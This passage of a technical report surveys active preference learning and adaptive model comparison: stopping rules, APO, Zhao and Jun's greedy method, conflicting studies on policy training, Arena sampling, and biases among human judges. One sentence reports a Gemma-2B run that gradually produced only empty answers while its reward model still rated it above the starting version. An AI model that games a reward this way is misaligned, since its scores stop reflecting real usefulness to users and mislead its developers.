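| When collection ends | When the evidence passes a threshold set by δ | When the budget or the list of prompts runs out |
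| Guarantee | A wrong choice with probability at most δ, if the assumptions hold | Usually none; developers measure accuracy afterwards on held-out comparisons |
| Reuse of the data | Plenty about the leaders, little about the rest | Suitable for training later reward models and policies |

In active preference learning, an algorithm picks the comparisons, but the result is still a reward model or a newly trained policy, and data collection usually ends when the budget runs out.

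### Why a good reward model is a different target

Ordering every pair correctly can take far more comparisons than finding the winner. Suppose A beats each of nine rivals with probability 0.60, and each rival beats those ranked below it with probability 0.51. With δ = 0.05, a team that assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists needs at least 1,184 comparisons to identify A. Ordering all 45 pairs correctly, without assuming that the pairs are related, takes at least 478,000 comparisons, nearly all of them between rivals that the team will not release.

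A highly accurate reward model can still pick the wrong version. If it correctly orders nine of the ten pairs among five versions, it is 90 per cent accurate, but if the tenth pair is the top two, it picks the second-best version. Mistakes are most likely between versions of similar quality.

A reward model also has to get the sizes of the differences between results right, because training raises the average score. Knowing which of two results is better isn't enough, as the example with a safe and a risky action showed.

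Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model should do more than find the best answer, since it could identify the best of three answers and still rank the other two in the wrong order. How much this matters depends on the use. If a team generates eight answers and shows users only the highest-scoring one, the order of the other seven is irrelevant. But the order of mediocre answers matters a lot when the team is training a policy that mostly writes mediocre answers at first. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

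### Designs based on the information matrix

Many active methods choose comparisons by how much they reveal about the reward model's weights. Suppose each option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, and let z be the difference between the two compared options' features. A comparison with preference probability p adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix H. With enough data, zᵀH⁻¹z is approximately the variance of the estimated difference in utility.

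Two classical designs use this matrix:

- **D-optimal design** maximises the determinant of H, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for all the weights together.
- **G-optimal design** minimises the largest variance zᵀH⁻¹z among the pairs.

Both aim for good estimates everywhere, whichever option is ahead. A design for finding the winner concentrates on the differences that could change the winner, as in the game between designer and adversary in the section on lower bounds. The three-option example shows the contrast. Here each option has its own utility, and we calculate both plans from the true probabilities under Bradley–Terry:

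| Plan | A–B | A–C | B–C | Comparisons needed to identify A at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the determinant | 37% | 28% | 35% | 264 |
| Rule out rival winners | 86.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 147 |

The difference is larger with A, B and eight copies of C. The D-optimal plan uses 68 per cent of its comparisons on pairs of copies and only 6 per cent on A against B, so it needs at least 1,188 comparisons to identify A. Equal shares need at least 1,362, and an adaptive plan needs at least 294 even without the utility model. The D-optimal plan makes sense if the aim is to learn all ten utilities, which is reasonable for a reward model whose later uses are unknown.

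### Choosing prompts as well as answers

The best answer depends on the prompt. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) formalised this as an active contextual dueling bandit problem. In each round, the algorithm picks a prompt (the "context") and two answers, and a judge says which answer is better. The goal is a policy that picks a good answer to every prompt. The policy's shortfall is the largest difference, across all prompts, between the reward of the best answer and the reward of the answer it picks.

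Their algorithm estimates each answer's Borda score, which is its chance of beating a random answer to the same prompt. It picks the prompt where the value of the best answer is most uncertain, then compares the most promising answer with a random one. Under smoothness conditions, the shortfall after T comparisons is at most of order 1/√T. Das and colleagues object that using a random answer wastes comparisons, because a judge will nearly always prefer the other one. Mehta and colleagues also consider the Borda score unsuitable for language models, because a random string of tokens is obviously worse than a real sentence.

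Active Preference Optimization (APO), by Das and colleagues, chooses both answers actively. After each comparison, it refits the weights, finds the prompt and pair of answers whose difference in reward is most uncertain, and asks a judge to compare the two answers. The final policy picks the answer with the highest reward under the average of all the weight estimates.

Das and colleagues constructed a case in which choosing prompts at random leaves a shortfall that doesn't shrink. The case has N prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The reward depends on two features, with true weights α × (1/2, √3/2).

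1. On N − 1 ordinary prompts, the better answer minus the worse has the feature difference (1, 0). On one odd prompt, the difference is (−1/2, √3/2). In both cases the better answer leads by α/2 in reward.
2. The team makes T comparisons on random prompts, where T is much smaller than N. It misses the odd prompt with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
3. Das and colleagues set α = 2 ln(N − 1), so that judges prefer the better answer with probability 1 − 1/N. All T votes on ordinary prompts then favour the better answer with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
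4. If both of these things happen, the best-fitting weights within the allowed length are (α, 0). These are right on every ordinary prompt, but on the odd prompt they favour the worse answer by α/2.

The probability of this failure is at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 500 comparisons, it is at least 90 per cent, and the shortfall on the odd prompt is 9.2. APO would select the odd prompt by its second comparison, because uncertainty is greatest there. One correct vote on each kind of prompt is then enough for the best fit to equal the true weights.

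**The guarantee for APO.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most proportional to

d × √(κ/T)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the allowed length of the weight vector. The number κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) that the assumed limits allow. It is 4 if every comparison is a coin toss and about 100 if preference probabilities can reach 0.99. The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, known features of bounded length, and rewards that are exactly weighted sums of those features.

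These two results don't show that active choice beats random choice on the same problem, and the direct calculation is better evidence for active choice than the theorem for APO. In the case with the odd prompt, κ is about N², or 100 million for 10,000 prompts. The bound for APO is then uninformative unless there are far more comparisons than prompts, and with that many comparisons, choosing prompts at random would work too. Even 50,000 random comparisons would miss the odd prompt less than 1 per cent of the time.

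The measure of shortfall also favours active methods. A shortfall of 9.2 on one prompt is less than 0.001 when averaged over all 10,000. A team that cares about typical users would hardly notice it, but a team worried about rare dangerous requests might.

Das and colleagues tested a batch version of APO that selects the most uncertain pairs from an existing collection. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, a reward model trained on the 5 per cent of 5,000 comparisons that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 per cent. They also used Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. After training on 2,000 comparisons, the policy from APO beat the policy from random selection 60 to 40, as scored by another reward model. They had built the training pool with many close pairs and few easy ones, which they expected to make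 random selection do worse, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary data.

### Getting the order of every pair right

APO chooses comparisons with wide confidence intervals, but Zhao and Jun point out that a wide interval can already show which answer is better. If the interval for the difference in reward between two answers runs from 1 to 5, the first answer is clearly better. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.2, the order is still unknown, although the interval is much narrower.

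They consider a pool of n pairs of answers and want the correct order of every pair with probability at least 1 − δ. If θ is the true weight vector, the reward difference for a pair is zᵀθ. Their design chooses the shares of comparisons that minimise

the largest value, over all pairs, of √(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |zᵀθ|

The numerator is the uncertainty about the difference, and the denominator is the size of the difference. G-optimal design leaves out the denominator. XY-optimal design, a method for finding a single winner, includes a denominator but applies the ratio to differences between options. In this problem, each option is already a pair of answers, so it is compared with zero instead of with another option.

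The true weights are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds:

1. Collect a warm-up set with a G-optimal design and fit the weights.
2. Choose the shares that most reduce the uncertainty about the unsettled pairs, and collect enough comparisons to bring their margins of error below a target.
3. Refit the weights. Remove every pair whose estimated difference is larger than the target, halve the target and repeat step 2 until no pairs are left.
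4. Repeat all the comparisons from these rounds with new answers, and fit the final reward model to the new answers only.

The last step is needed because the confidence bound assumes that the choice of comparisons didn't depend on the answers used for fitting. This step doubles the number of comparisons in the main rounds.

Let ρ* be the square of the smallest achievable ratio, and Δ the smallest reward difference in the pool. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of comparisons is at most proportional to

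ln(4/Δ) × ln(n²/δ) × (ρ* + ρ₀) + warm-up

apart from smaller terms. The term ρ₀ depends on the largest variance but not on how close the pairs are. Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound by the change-of-measure argument. Apart from logarithmic factors, the ρ* term exceeds this bound by a factor of at most 1.4 if no preference probability is above 0.9, and 12.6 if they can reach 0.99.

Only the ρ* term is close to optimal, and the warm-up can be much larger. For the synthetic test, which had 100 pairs and 15 features, the warm-up formula requires more than six million comparisons at δ = 0.05. The practical version in that test had a warm-up of 75 comparisons and reused all its data when fitting the weights, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

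The objective may be too strict. A pool of several thousand pairs is likely to include some that are practically tied, and the algorithm can't stop until it has ordered them. Ordering such a pair wrongly does almost no harm to a reward model. A margin like the ε in the (ε, δ) guarantee would let the algorithm stop without resolving these near-ties.

**The greedy method.** Their simpler method always picks the pair with the largest value of

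margin of error − |estimated difference|

Suppose there are d unrelated pairs. One has a small reward difference ε, and the others all have a difference of 1. APO's rule spreads comparisons almost evenly across the pairs and needs about d/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, while the greedy method needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on Anthropic's comparisons, in batches of 50 and over 50 random splits of the data. They trained only the final layer of the reward model. The greedy method ordered held-out pairs more accurately than random selection, APO, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little. Sampling the pairs with the smallest estimated differences started slowly and caught up later.

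In a second test, each reward model chose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models graded the choices. The results favoured the greedy method over every alternative, though some confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

### Does active selection produce better policies?

Two studies trained policies on actively chosen comparisons and reported conflicting results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reported equal or better results with as little as one sixth of the data, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit.

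Melikidze and colleagues collected answers to about 60,000 prompts from 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, an algorithm picked two of the 30 answers, and a large language model judged them. The algorithm used 20 small networks, which it retrained after every 64 prompts, to estimate each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. The researchers then used the comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and, separately, a reward model.

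Their two new rules look for a large difference in quality. DRTS draws a plausible score for each answer at random and picks the highest, then draws again and picks the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer's optimistic score most exceeds the other's pessimistic score. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average across four benchmarks and 0.290 on a reward-model test:

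| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain in policy | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

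Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones, which is the source of the "one sixth" figure. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the original data. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward model gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, nearly the same as for random pairs. The policy gains fell only slightly, to 0.114 and 0.101.

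The two standard bandit rules in the table did worse than random pairs for training a policy. Double Thompson sampling was good at finding strong answers, but it then compared them with each other, and the policy learned little from the differences. A rule designed to find the best answer can therefore collect poor training data.

The best result for the policy came from always labelling a large Qwen model's answer as better than a small Qwen model's answer, without any judging. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from the contrast between good and bad answers rather than from resolving uncertainty. However, the same rule produced a poor reward model and did less well with two other training methods.

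Oh and colleagues found evidence against active selection in online DPO, in which the policy being trained writes all the candidate answers. Their active rule first picks the prompts where the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score calculated from how much training has changed the probability of each answer. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using reward models and GPT-5 models as judges, and measured how often each trained policy beat its starting version.

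The 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-5 as judge, had a win rate of 54.7 per cent with random selection and 49.0 per cent with active selection. A smaller model trained for harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as judge, reached 85.1 per cent with random selection and 66.4 per cent with active selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 model as judge. Each average covers only three runs, and some runs varied widely.

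Active selection sometimes prevented a large loss of accuracy. When a weak reward model judged harmlessness, random selection reduced Gemma-2B's accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 12 percentage points, while active selection reduced it by only 0.4. The result was reversed for a Llama model on general instructions. Active selection also took 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time could be worthwhile if each comparison needs a medical expert, but not if a cheap model does the judging.

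Win rates were an unreliable measure in some of these tests. In one run, Gemma-2B gradually stopped producing text, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The reward model used to train it still rated it above the starting version more than 70 per cent of the time.

### What could explain the conflict

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | One large language model | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
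| Candidate answers | From 30 different models | From the policy being trained |
| Active rule | Large difference in quality, allowing for uncertainty | Unpredictable prompts, then large differences in implicit reward |
| Policies trained | 8 billion parameters | Up to 7 billion parameters |
| Main outcome | Benchmarks and a reward-model test | Win rate against the starting version, with benchmarks as a check |

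The most likely explanation is the difference in candidate answers. When 30 very different models answer a prompt, some answers are excellent and others terrible, and a good selection rule can pair answers that differ widely in quality. Answers from a single policy are more alike, so choosing among them gains less. Melikidze and colleagues found that the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017 when they used only the 15 largest models. With the five largest and five smallest, it was 0.090. They didn't test random pairs from the 15 largest models, so it's unclear whether active selection still beat random selection there.

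The rules also used different information. Melikidze and colleagues based their quality estimates on a model that was already good at predicting preferences, so part of the saving depended on earlier annotation. Oh and colleagues used only the policy's own probabilities, which may be a poor guide to quality early in training. Both rules tend to select pairs with large differences, so this tendency alone can't explain the conflict.

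The training method probably matters too. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, Melikidze and colleagues measured gains of 0.158 and 0.181 for DRTS, compared with 0.123 and 0.166 for random pairs. This advantage was much smaller than with DPO. The trained policies are too similar in size for size to explain much. Both studies used AI judges, so neither shows how much human annotation active selection would save.

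The studies agree that selecting for uncertainty or for the best answers doesn't reliably beat random selection when the aim is to train a policy. Zhao and Jun's greedy method succeeded on a different measure, how well a reward model orders answers, so their result is consistent with this. Comparing two nearly equal answers helps locate the point where the preference changes, but a policy that trains directly on that single vote may be learning from a nearly random choice.

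### Active choice without a stopping rule

Most of these methods choose comparisons actively but have no rule that stops collection once the chance of error is low enough:

| Method | When collection ends | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | After T comparisons | Shortfall of order 1/√T |
| APO | After T comparisons | Shortfall of order 1/√T |
| Greedy method of Zhao and Jun | When the budget runs out | None for the final reward model |
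| Round-based method of Zhao and Jun | When every pair is settled | Every pair in the right order with probability at least 1 − δ |
| DRTS and DeltaUCB | When the prompts run out | None |
| Active rule tested by Oh and colleagues | After a fixed number of training steps | None |

A bound of order 1/√T is hard to use as a stopping rule because the team would need the hidden constants and a value for κ. Even then, as with PSPL, the bound would limit the loss of reward, not the chance of a wrong choice.

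Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to rewards that aren't weighted sums of known features. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, they use a neural network to estimate rewards. Their algorithm picks the prompt much as APO does, then compares the answer that has the highest estimated reward to a promising but uncertain alternative. They proved that the shortfall shrinks as the data grow. The number of comparisons needn't be fixed in advance, but they give no test for when to stop.

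Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, come closer to a stopping rule. Their algorithm requests a comparison only when its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold. It makes at most on the order of d²/Δ² requests, however many prompts arrive, where Δ is the smallest reward gap between the best answer and a worse one. But the threshold depends on Δ, which isn't known in advance, and the algorithm never signals that it has found the best answers. In the practical version, the model's own predictions replace human labels for pairs where it is confident. This version used about half as many human comparisons as ordinary DPO and scored slightly higher on a set of benchmarks.

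Zhao and Jun's round-based method is the exception, since it has both a stopping rule and a stated error probability. Its guarantee covers the order of every pair in the pool, which is more than a team needs to choose a winner and, as the warm-up shows, can require far more comparisons.

### The practical case for passive data

Passive collection is faster when many annotators are available. A hundred people can work through a fixed list of 5,000 pairs at the same time, whereas an adaptive method has to wait for answers before picking the next pairs. Mehta and colleagues add that training a neural network on one comparison at a time would be very inefficient. Active methods for language models therefore usually work in batches.

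Batches are a minor problem for the stopping rules in this report. At a steady 60 per cent share, the mixture rule for A against B would stop after 280 comparisons, or after 300 if the team checked it only after every 50. The guarantee still holds, but the team has to wait for six rounds of answers. Batches can do more harm when an algorithm picks the most uncertain pairs. The practical version of APO updates its uncertainty only after each batch, so all 50 pairs in a batch might measure nearly the same thing.

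Passive data are also easier to reuse. In the three-option example, the best plan without a utility model includes no comparisons of B with C. If the team later had to withdraw A, it would have no direct evidence about which of the other two to release. Anthropic published comparisons of helpful and harmless answers in 2022, and Das and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues, Zhao and Jun, and Oh and colleagues all used them for experiments that the original annotators couldn't have anticipated.

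Random prompts also help in choosing a winner, because the preference probability p(A, B) is an average over the prompts that users send, and a random sample estimates that average directly. If an algorithm picks unusual or difficult prompts instead, A's share of wins may be a poor estimate of the average, and the usual stopping rules no longer control the error rate. A team can therefore choose the pair of versions adaptively, but it should still draw the prompts at random or correct for how it selected them.

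A team can combine passive and adaptive collection, because confidence sequences are valid for both. If an existing random collection records which version wrote each answer, the team can start from those votes and add adaptive comparisons only between the leading versions that are still too close to separate. This doesn't work if both answers in every pair came from the same version, because those votes don't compare versions.

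## Human judges in practice

The most direct use of adaptive comparison is choosing among finished models by human vote. In simulations with stored votes, it requires far fewer votes, but few systems in use have a δ guarantee. Any such guarantee depends on how the team recruits and questions its judges.

### How many votes adaptive choice saves

*Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) replayed human judgments of text-generating systems to see how many votes adaptive methods would have needed. Its 13 datasets cover translation, summarisation, paraphrasing, grammar correction and turning data into text, with 7 to 28 systems in each. The study tested 13 algorithms and counted the votes each one needed before it identified the true winner in at least 190 of 200 runs. RMED, an algorithm designed for low regret, performed best, needing on average 80 per cent fewer votes than a method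 that gives every pair the same number.

They then added automatic metrics, programs that predict which of two texts people would prefer. The most effective version first drops systems that the metric rates as clearly bad, then collects human votes only on texts for which the metric's prediction is uncertain. With a metric trained on earlier human judgments, this reduced the number of votes by a further 89.5 per cent on average.

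| Dataset | Systems | Equal votes on every pair | RMED | RMED with trained metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–English translation | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 76 |
| Grammar correction (CoNLL) | 13 | 61,369 | 9,364 | 782 |
| Data to text | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 | 40 |
| Paraphrasing | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 2,247 |

The paraphrasing dataset has only 151,148 human judgments, so the simulation must have reused them. Mohankumar and Khapra measured the 5 per cent error rate by counting errors against a winner they already knew, so it isn't a δ guarantee. A team with new models doesn't know the winner and would have no signal to stop.

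A poor metric can waste votes or change the winner. With a different metric, the combined method needed 9,995 votes on the grammar dataset, more than RMED alone. On summaries, every metric did worse than guessing. Suppose people prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time, but a metric picks A only 40 per cent of the time. If half the answers come from the metric, A wins only 47.5 per cent of comparisons, so collecting more data makes the method more likely to choose B, which is the wrong answer.

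*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses human votes to correct this bias. Its method, PP-Rank, averages an AI judge's predictions over many prompts that have no human votes. It then adds the average difference between the human votes and the predictions on prompts that have both. In the example, the AI judge's 0.40 plus a correction of 0.15 gives the right value, 0.55. The method gives less weight to an AI judge that predicts human votes poorly. Its error limit is approximate and applies at a time chosen in advance, so the team can't stop as soon as the result looks clear.

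### Which systems have a δ guarantee

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly an algorithm can rank agents across many tasks. In each round, the algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The data were synthetic scores and published results for eight agents on 57 Atari games, with no human votes. Averaging the scores worked very well on synthetic tasks that mostly ranked the agents similarly, but it had the largest error on Atari. Elo ratings, which use only wins and losses, were reliable on both. Most of the algorithms picked agents at random, so the results are more informative about how to combine scores than about which pairs to compare. The paper reports only accuracy and leaves guarantees to future work.

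Arena also picks models largely at random. According to its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, each public model typically has the same chance of selection, but new and leading models get a higher chance. Arena then reweights the votes because these higher chances could bias the scores if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

The platform's researchers had earlier proposed a more adaptive rule. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described the site when it had about 240,000 votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) gives a version of their active rule for a single model, which picks the opponent with the largest value of

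√(V/N) − √(V/(N + 1))

Here V is the estimated variance of the difference between the two models' utilities, and N is the number of votes on that pair. The rule picks the pair where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, whether or not that pair affects which model ranks first.

Commercial aims also influence the sampling. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 per cent. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve its users' experience. This aim is closer to minimising regret than to identifying the best model with the fewest votes.

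Arena lists a model once its rating "stabilizes", which takes at least 1,000 votes. This is not a δ-correct stopping rule. Even if all 1,000 votes compared the model with a single rival and split evenly, the mixture method would leave a margin of about plus or minus 5.6 percentage points. Sargent and colleagues report that, in October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have had any rank from 1 to 29.

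In another large study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 LLMs in conversation. An adaptive algorithm picked pairs whose result was hard to predict. The study's statistical model gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best. That probability is a degree of belief that depends on the statistical model and its initial assumptions, so it doesn't guarantee an error rate of at most δ.

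SERPANT, the method in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026), comes closest to a δ guarantee for votes between language models. It chooses pairs in a kind of tournament and limits the chance of ever making a false claim about the ranking, however often the team checks. Khosravi and Huo (2026) explain in *Rank Confidence Sequences* that it divides the error allowance equally among all ordered pairs. Under that division, with five models, the mixture rule and one model steadily winning 60 per cent of the votes, a pair would take about 440 votes, compared with about 355 if the team only wants the winner.

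| System | What it reports | Error guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| RMED, as tested by Mohankumar and Khapra | Accuracy in simulated runs | None |
| Algorithms tested by Lanctot and colleagues | Distance from the correct ranking | None |
| Arena | Scores and ranges of possible ranks | No δ for the choice of winner |
| Petrova and colleagues | Probability of being best | None over repeated runs |
| PP-Rank | Sets of possible ranks | Approximate, at a time chosen in advance |
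| SERPANT | Claims about which model is better | Yes, at any time |

### Independent answers

The proof of the mixture rule requires that the next answer favours A with the same probability p, whatever the earlier answers were. This assumption can easily fail with human judges. Suppose 60 per cent of judges always prefer A, the rest always prefer B, and the team asks each judge ten questions in a row. The first judge gives the same answer every time, so the rule stops after eight votes and selects that judge's favourite. It is wrong in 40 per cent of runs, although δ is 0.05.

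The best fix is to draw a new judge at random for every comparison, so that the win probability p is the same each time two given policies are compared, as the proof requires. Similarly, if the team reuses a small set of prompts, its result may hold only for those prompts.

Recruiting a new person for each vote can be expensive. Petrova and colleagues, for example, let people take part more than once. A team that does this can average each judge's votes on a pair into one score between 0 and 1 and check the stopping rule only after each judge finishes. The rules based on Hoeffding's inequality also hold for these scores. The sample size is then the number of judges, so ten similar votes on a pair from one person count as one observation.

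### Stable preferences

The probability p may also change during the test. Suppose a new version wins 65 per cent of votes in its first week because its style is novel, but only 45 per cent afterwards. The mixture rule could stop after about 115 votes, all from the first week, and choose the new version even though most voters would soon prefer the other. The proof fails here because it assumes a single p for the whole test. A Hoeffding interval would still be valid for the average preference over the votes collected, but the team may not want to know that average.

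A team can't use a stopping rule to predict changes in judges' tastes, but it can keep the model versions fixed, spread the votes over a typical period and repeat the test later. Similarly, Arena marks scores as preliminary for models it tested before release until enough new votes arrive.

Adaptive methods are also sensitive to changes in who is voting, because they compare different pairs at different times. If weekday and weekend voters have different tastes, a model may seem to improve only because its later comparisons took place at the weekend. Running each batch over a full week, with its pairs in random order, reduces this risk.

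### One population of judges

A test can satisfy both of those assumptions and still use judges who don't represent the product's users. Suppose 70 per cent of younger users and 40 per cent of older users prefer A to B. If 80 per cent of the judges are young, A wins 64 per cent of their votes. If only 30 per cent of the product's users are young, A would win 49 per cent of votes among users. The procedure would correctly identify A as the judges' favourite, even though most users prefer B.

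Petrova and colleagues found differences of this kind. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over.

The simplest fix is to draw judges at random from the intended users. Otherwise the team can reweight the votes, as Petrova and colleagues did using census data. In the example, each older judge's vote would count as 3.5 votes and each younger judge's as 0.375. The stopping rule must allow for the larger weights, so the team must collect more votes. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics the team has recorded.

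Prompts also need to be chosen carefully, because *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that rankings vary systematically with the prompt. A policy that wins on everyday questions may lose on programming questions.

### Position, length and style

Suppose policy A would win 48 per cent of votes against policy B on merit, but being shown first adds 5 percentage points. If A always comes first, it wins 53 per cent, and a valid stopping rule will eventually lead to choosing A, the worse policy. If a coin toss decides the order for each comparison, A wins 53 per cent when it comes first and 43 per cent when it comes second, which averages to the correct 48 per cent.

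Showing answers in random order doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because an answer's length is the same in either position. If users want longer answers, that preference should count. If judges reward length only because they don't read carefully, the team could instruct all versions to write answers of similar length, or add length to the utility model. LMArena has used a similar adjustment to separate the emotional tone of answers from their substance. After such an adjustment, the error limit also depends on whether the model describes the effect of style correctly.

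### Judges who make mistakes

People often disagree about the same pair of answers. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) found that two annotators picked the same answer in 72.1 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

If every pair has a right answer and all judges err independently at the same rate, agreement of 72.1 per cent implies an error rate of about 17 per cent. At that rate, a policy A that gives the better answer to 60 per cent of prompts wins only 56.6 per cent of votes. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.6, so the team needs about 2.3 times as many votes as it would with perfect judges.

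Asking three judges about each prompt and taking the majority would reduce the error rate to 7.5 per cent, but would take about 4.1 times as many votes as using one perfect judge per prompt. Extra votes are therefore better used on new prompts, unless producing the answers is expensive.

The error rate δ still holds when judges differ in reliability if the team draws a judge at random for each vote. *Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to asking one judge of average accuracy. However, random selection can waste votes. If one judge in ten is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 55 per cent, the average is 58.5 per cent. Because the number of votes grows with 1/gap², random selection then needs about 22 times as many votes as asking only the best judge.

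Their δ-correct algorithm ranks all the options and learns which judges to trust as it goes:

1. Insert a new option into the ranked list by asking randomly chosen judges to compare it with options already there.
2. Once its position is clear, treat that position as correct and check each judge's answers against it.
3. Drop judges who are clearly less accurate than the best, and insert the next option.

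The proof assumes one true ranking and that every judge does better than chance on every pair. This is reasonable for questions with a right answer, such as which translation is more accurate. On questions of taste, the algorithm can't distinguish an honest judge with unusual preferences from a careless one, and may drop a whole group of judges who share a minority view. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts Elo ratings to account for annotators' varying abilities, and could have the same problem if "ability" partly means agreeing with the majority.

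### When groups want different things

Even a perfectly representative vote doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 16 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, while the others get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. Each person votes according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities multiplied by 4, so the first group nearly always picks A and the second picks B about 60 per cent of the time. B wins 50.6 per cent of the votes, and a δ-correct procedure would eventually name it, even though the average utility is 0.16 for A and 0.084 for B.

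Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study how to limit this loss in several groups at once. They measure the loss by distortion, the average utility of the best fixed choice divided by that of the policy. A fixed choice can be one answer or a random mix of answers that is the same for everyone. Choosing B in the example gives a distortion of 1.9.

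In their setting, there is one prompt with m possible answers, and each of T users makes one comparison. The users belong to K known groups, which may overlap, and the policy can give different answers to members of different groups. They consider two protocols:

- **Passive:** every pair of answers is equally likely.
- **Active:** one answer comes from the current policy and the other is a random choice among the rest.

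For each group of users, the GLHF algorithm keeps a mix of answers and a weight. For each user, it combines the mixes of the user's groups. After the vote, it updates all of those groups, correcting for how likely the protocol was to choose that pair. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

**The main theorem.** With probability at least 1 − δ, no fixed choice beats the policy in any group by more than

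8√x + 8x, where x = R × H / (T × p)

The lead is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, and p is the group's share of users. R is m − 1 for the active protocol and m(m − 1)/2 for the passive one. H grows only logarithmically with K/δ and very slowly with T. It also includes a limit on how far the policy may move from a reference policy.

Suppose there are five answers and four groups, the smallest with 20 per cent of users, and no effective limit on the policy. With δ = 0.05, it takes about 1.3 million active comparisons, or 3.3 million passive ones, to guarantee that no fixed choice wins more than 55 per cent of votes against the policy in any group. The theorem fixes the number of comparisons, T, in advance, so it has no stopping rule. δ bounds the probability that a fixed choice exceeds the 55 per cent limit, not the probability of choosing the wrong answer as the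 single best.

If individual users follow the Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by β, the distortion in every group approaches at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

as the number of comparisons grows. This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4. The limit gets worse as people vote more consistently, because a person who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm with one comparison per user can guarantee a better factor if group membership says nothing about preferences. But if nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the policy is free to choose it, the distortion approaches one.

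A test of GLHF used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate votes. In the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08 with GLHF, 1.12 when coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback, which learns one mixed policy for everyone. The single policy therefore left at least one group worse off than random service did.

In a second test, an AI model rated six answers to a question while playing different personas. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for the single policy. Most of the benefit came from giving different groups different policies, which a team that has to release one version can't do. Choosing comparisons actively helped less, reducing distortion from 1.09 to 1.08 for coffee and from 1.10 to 1.07 for the AI ratings.

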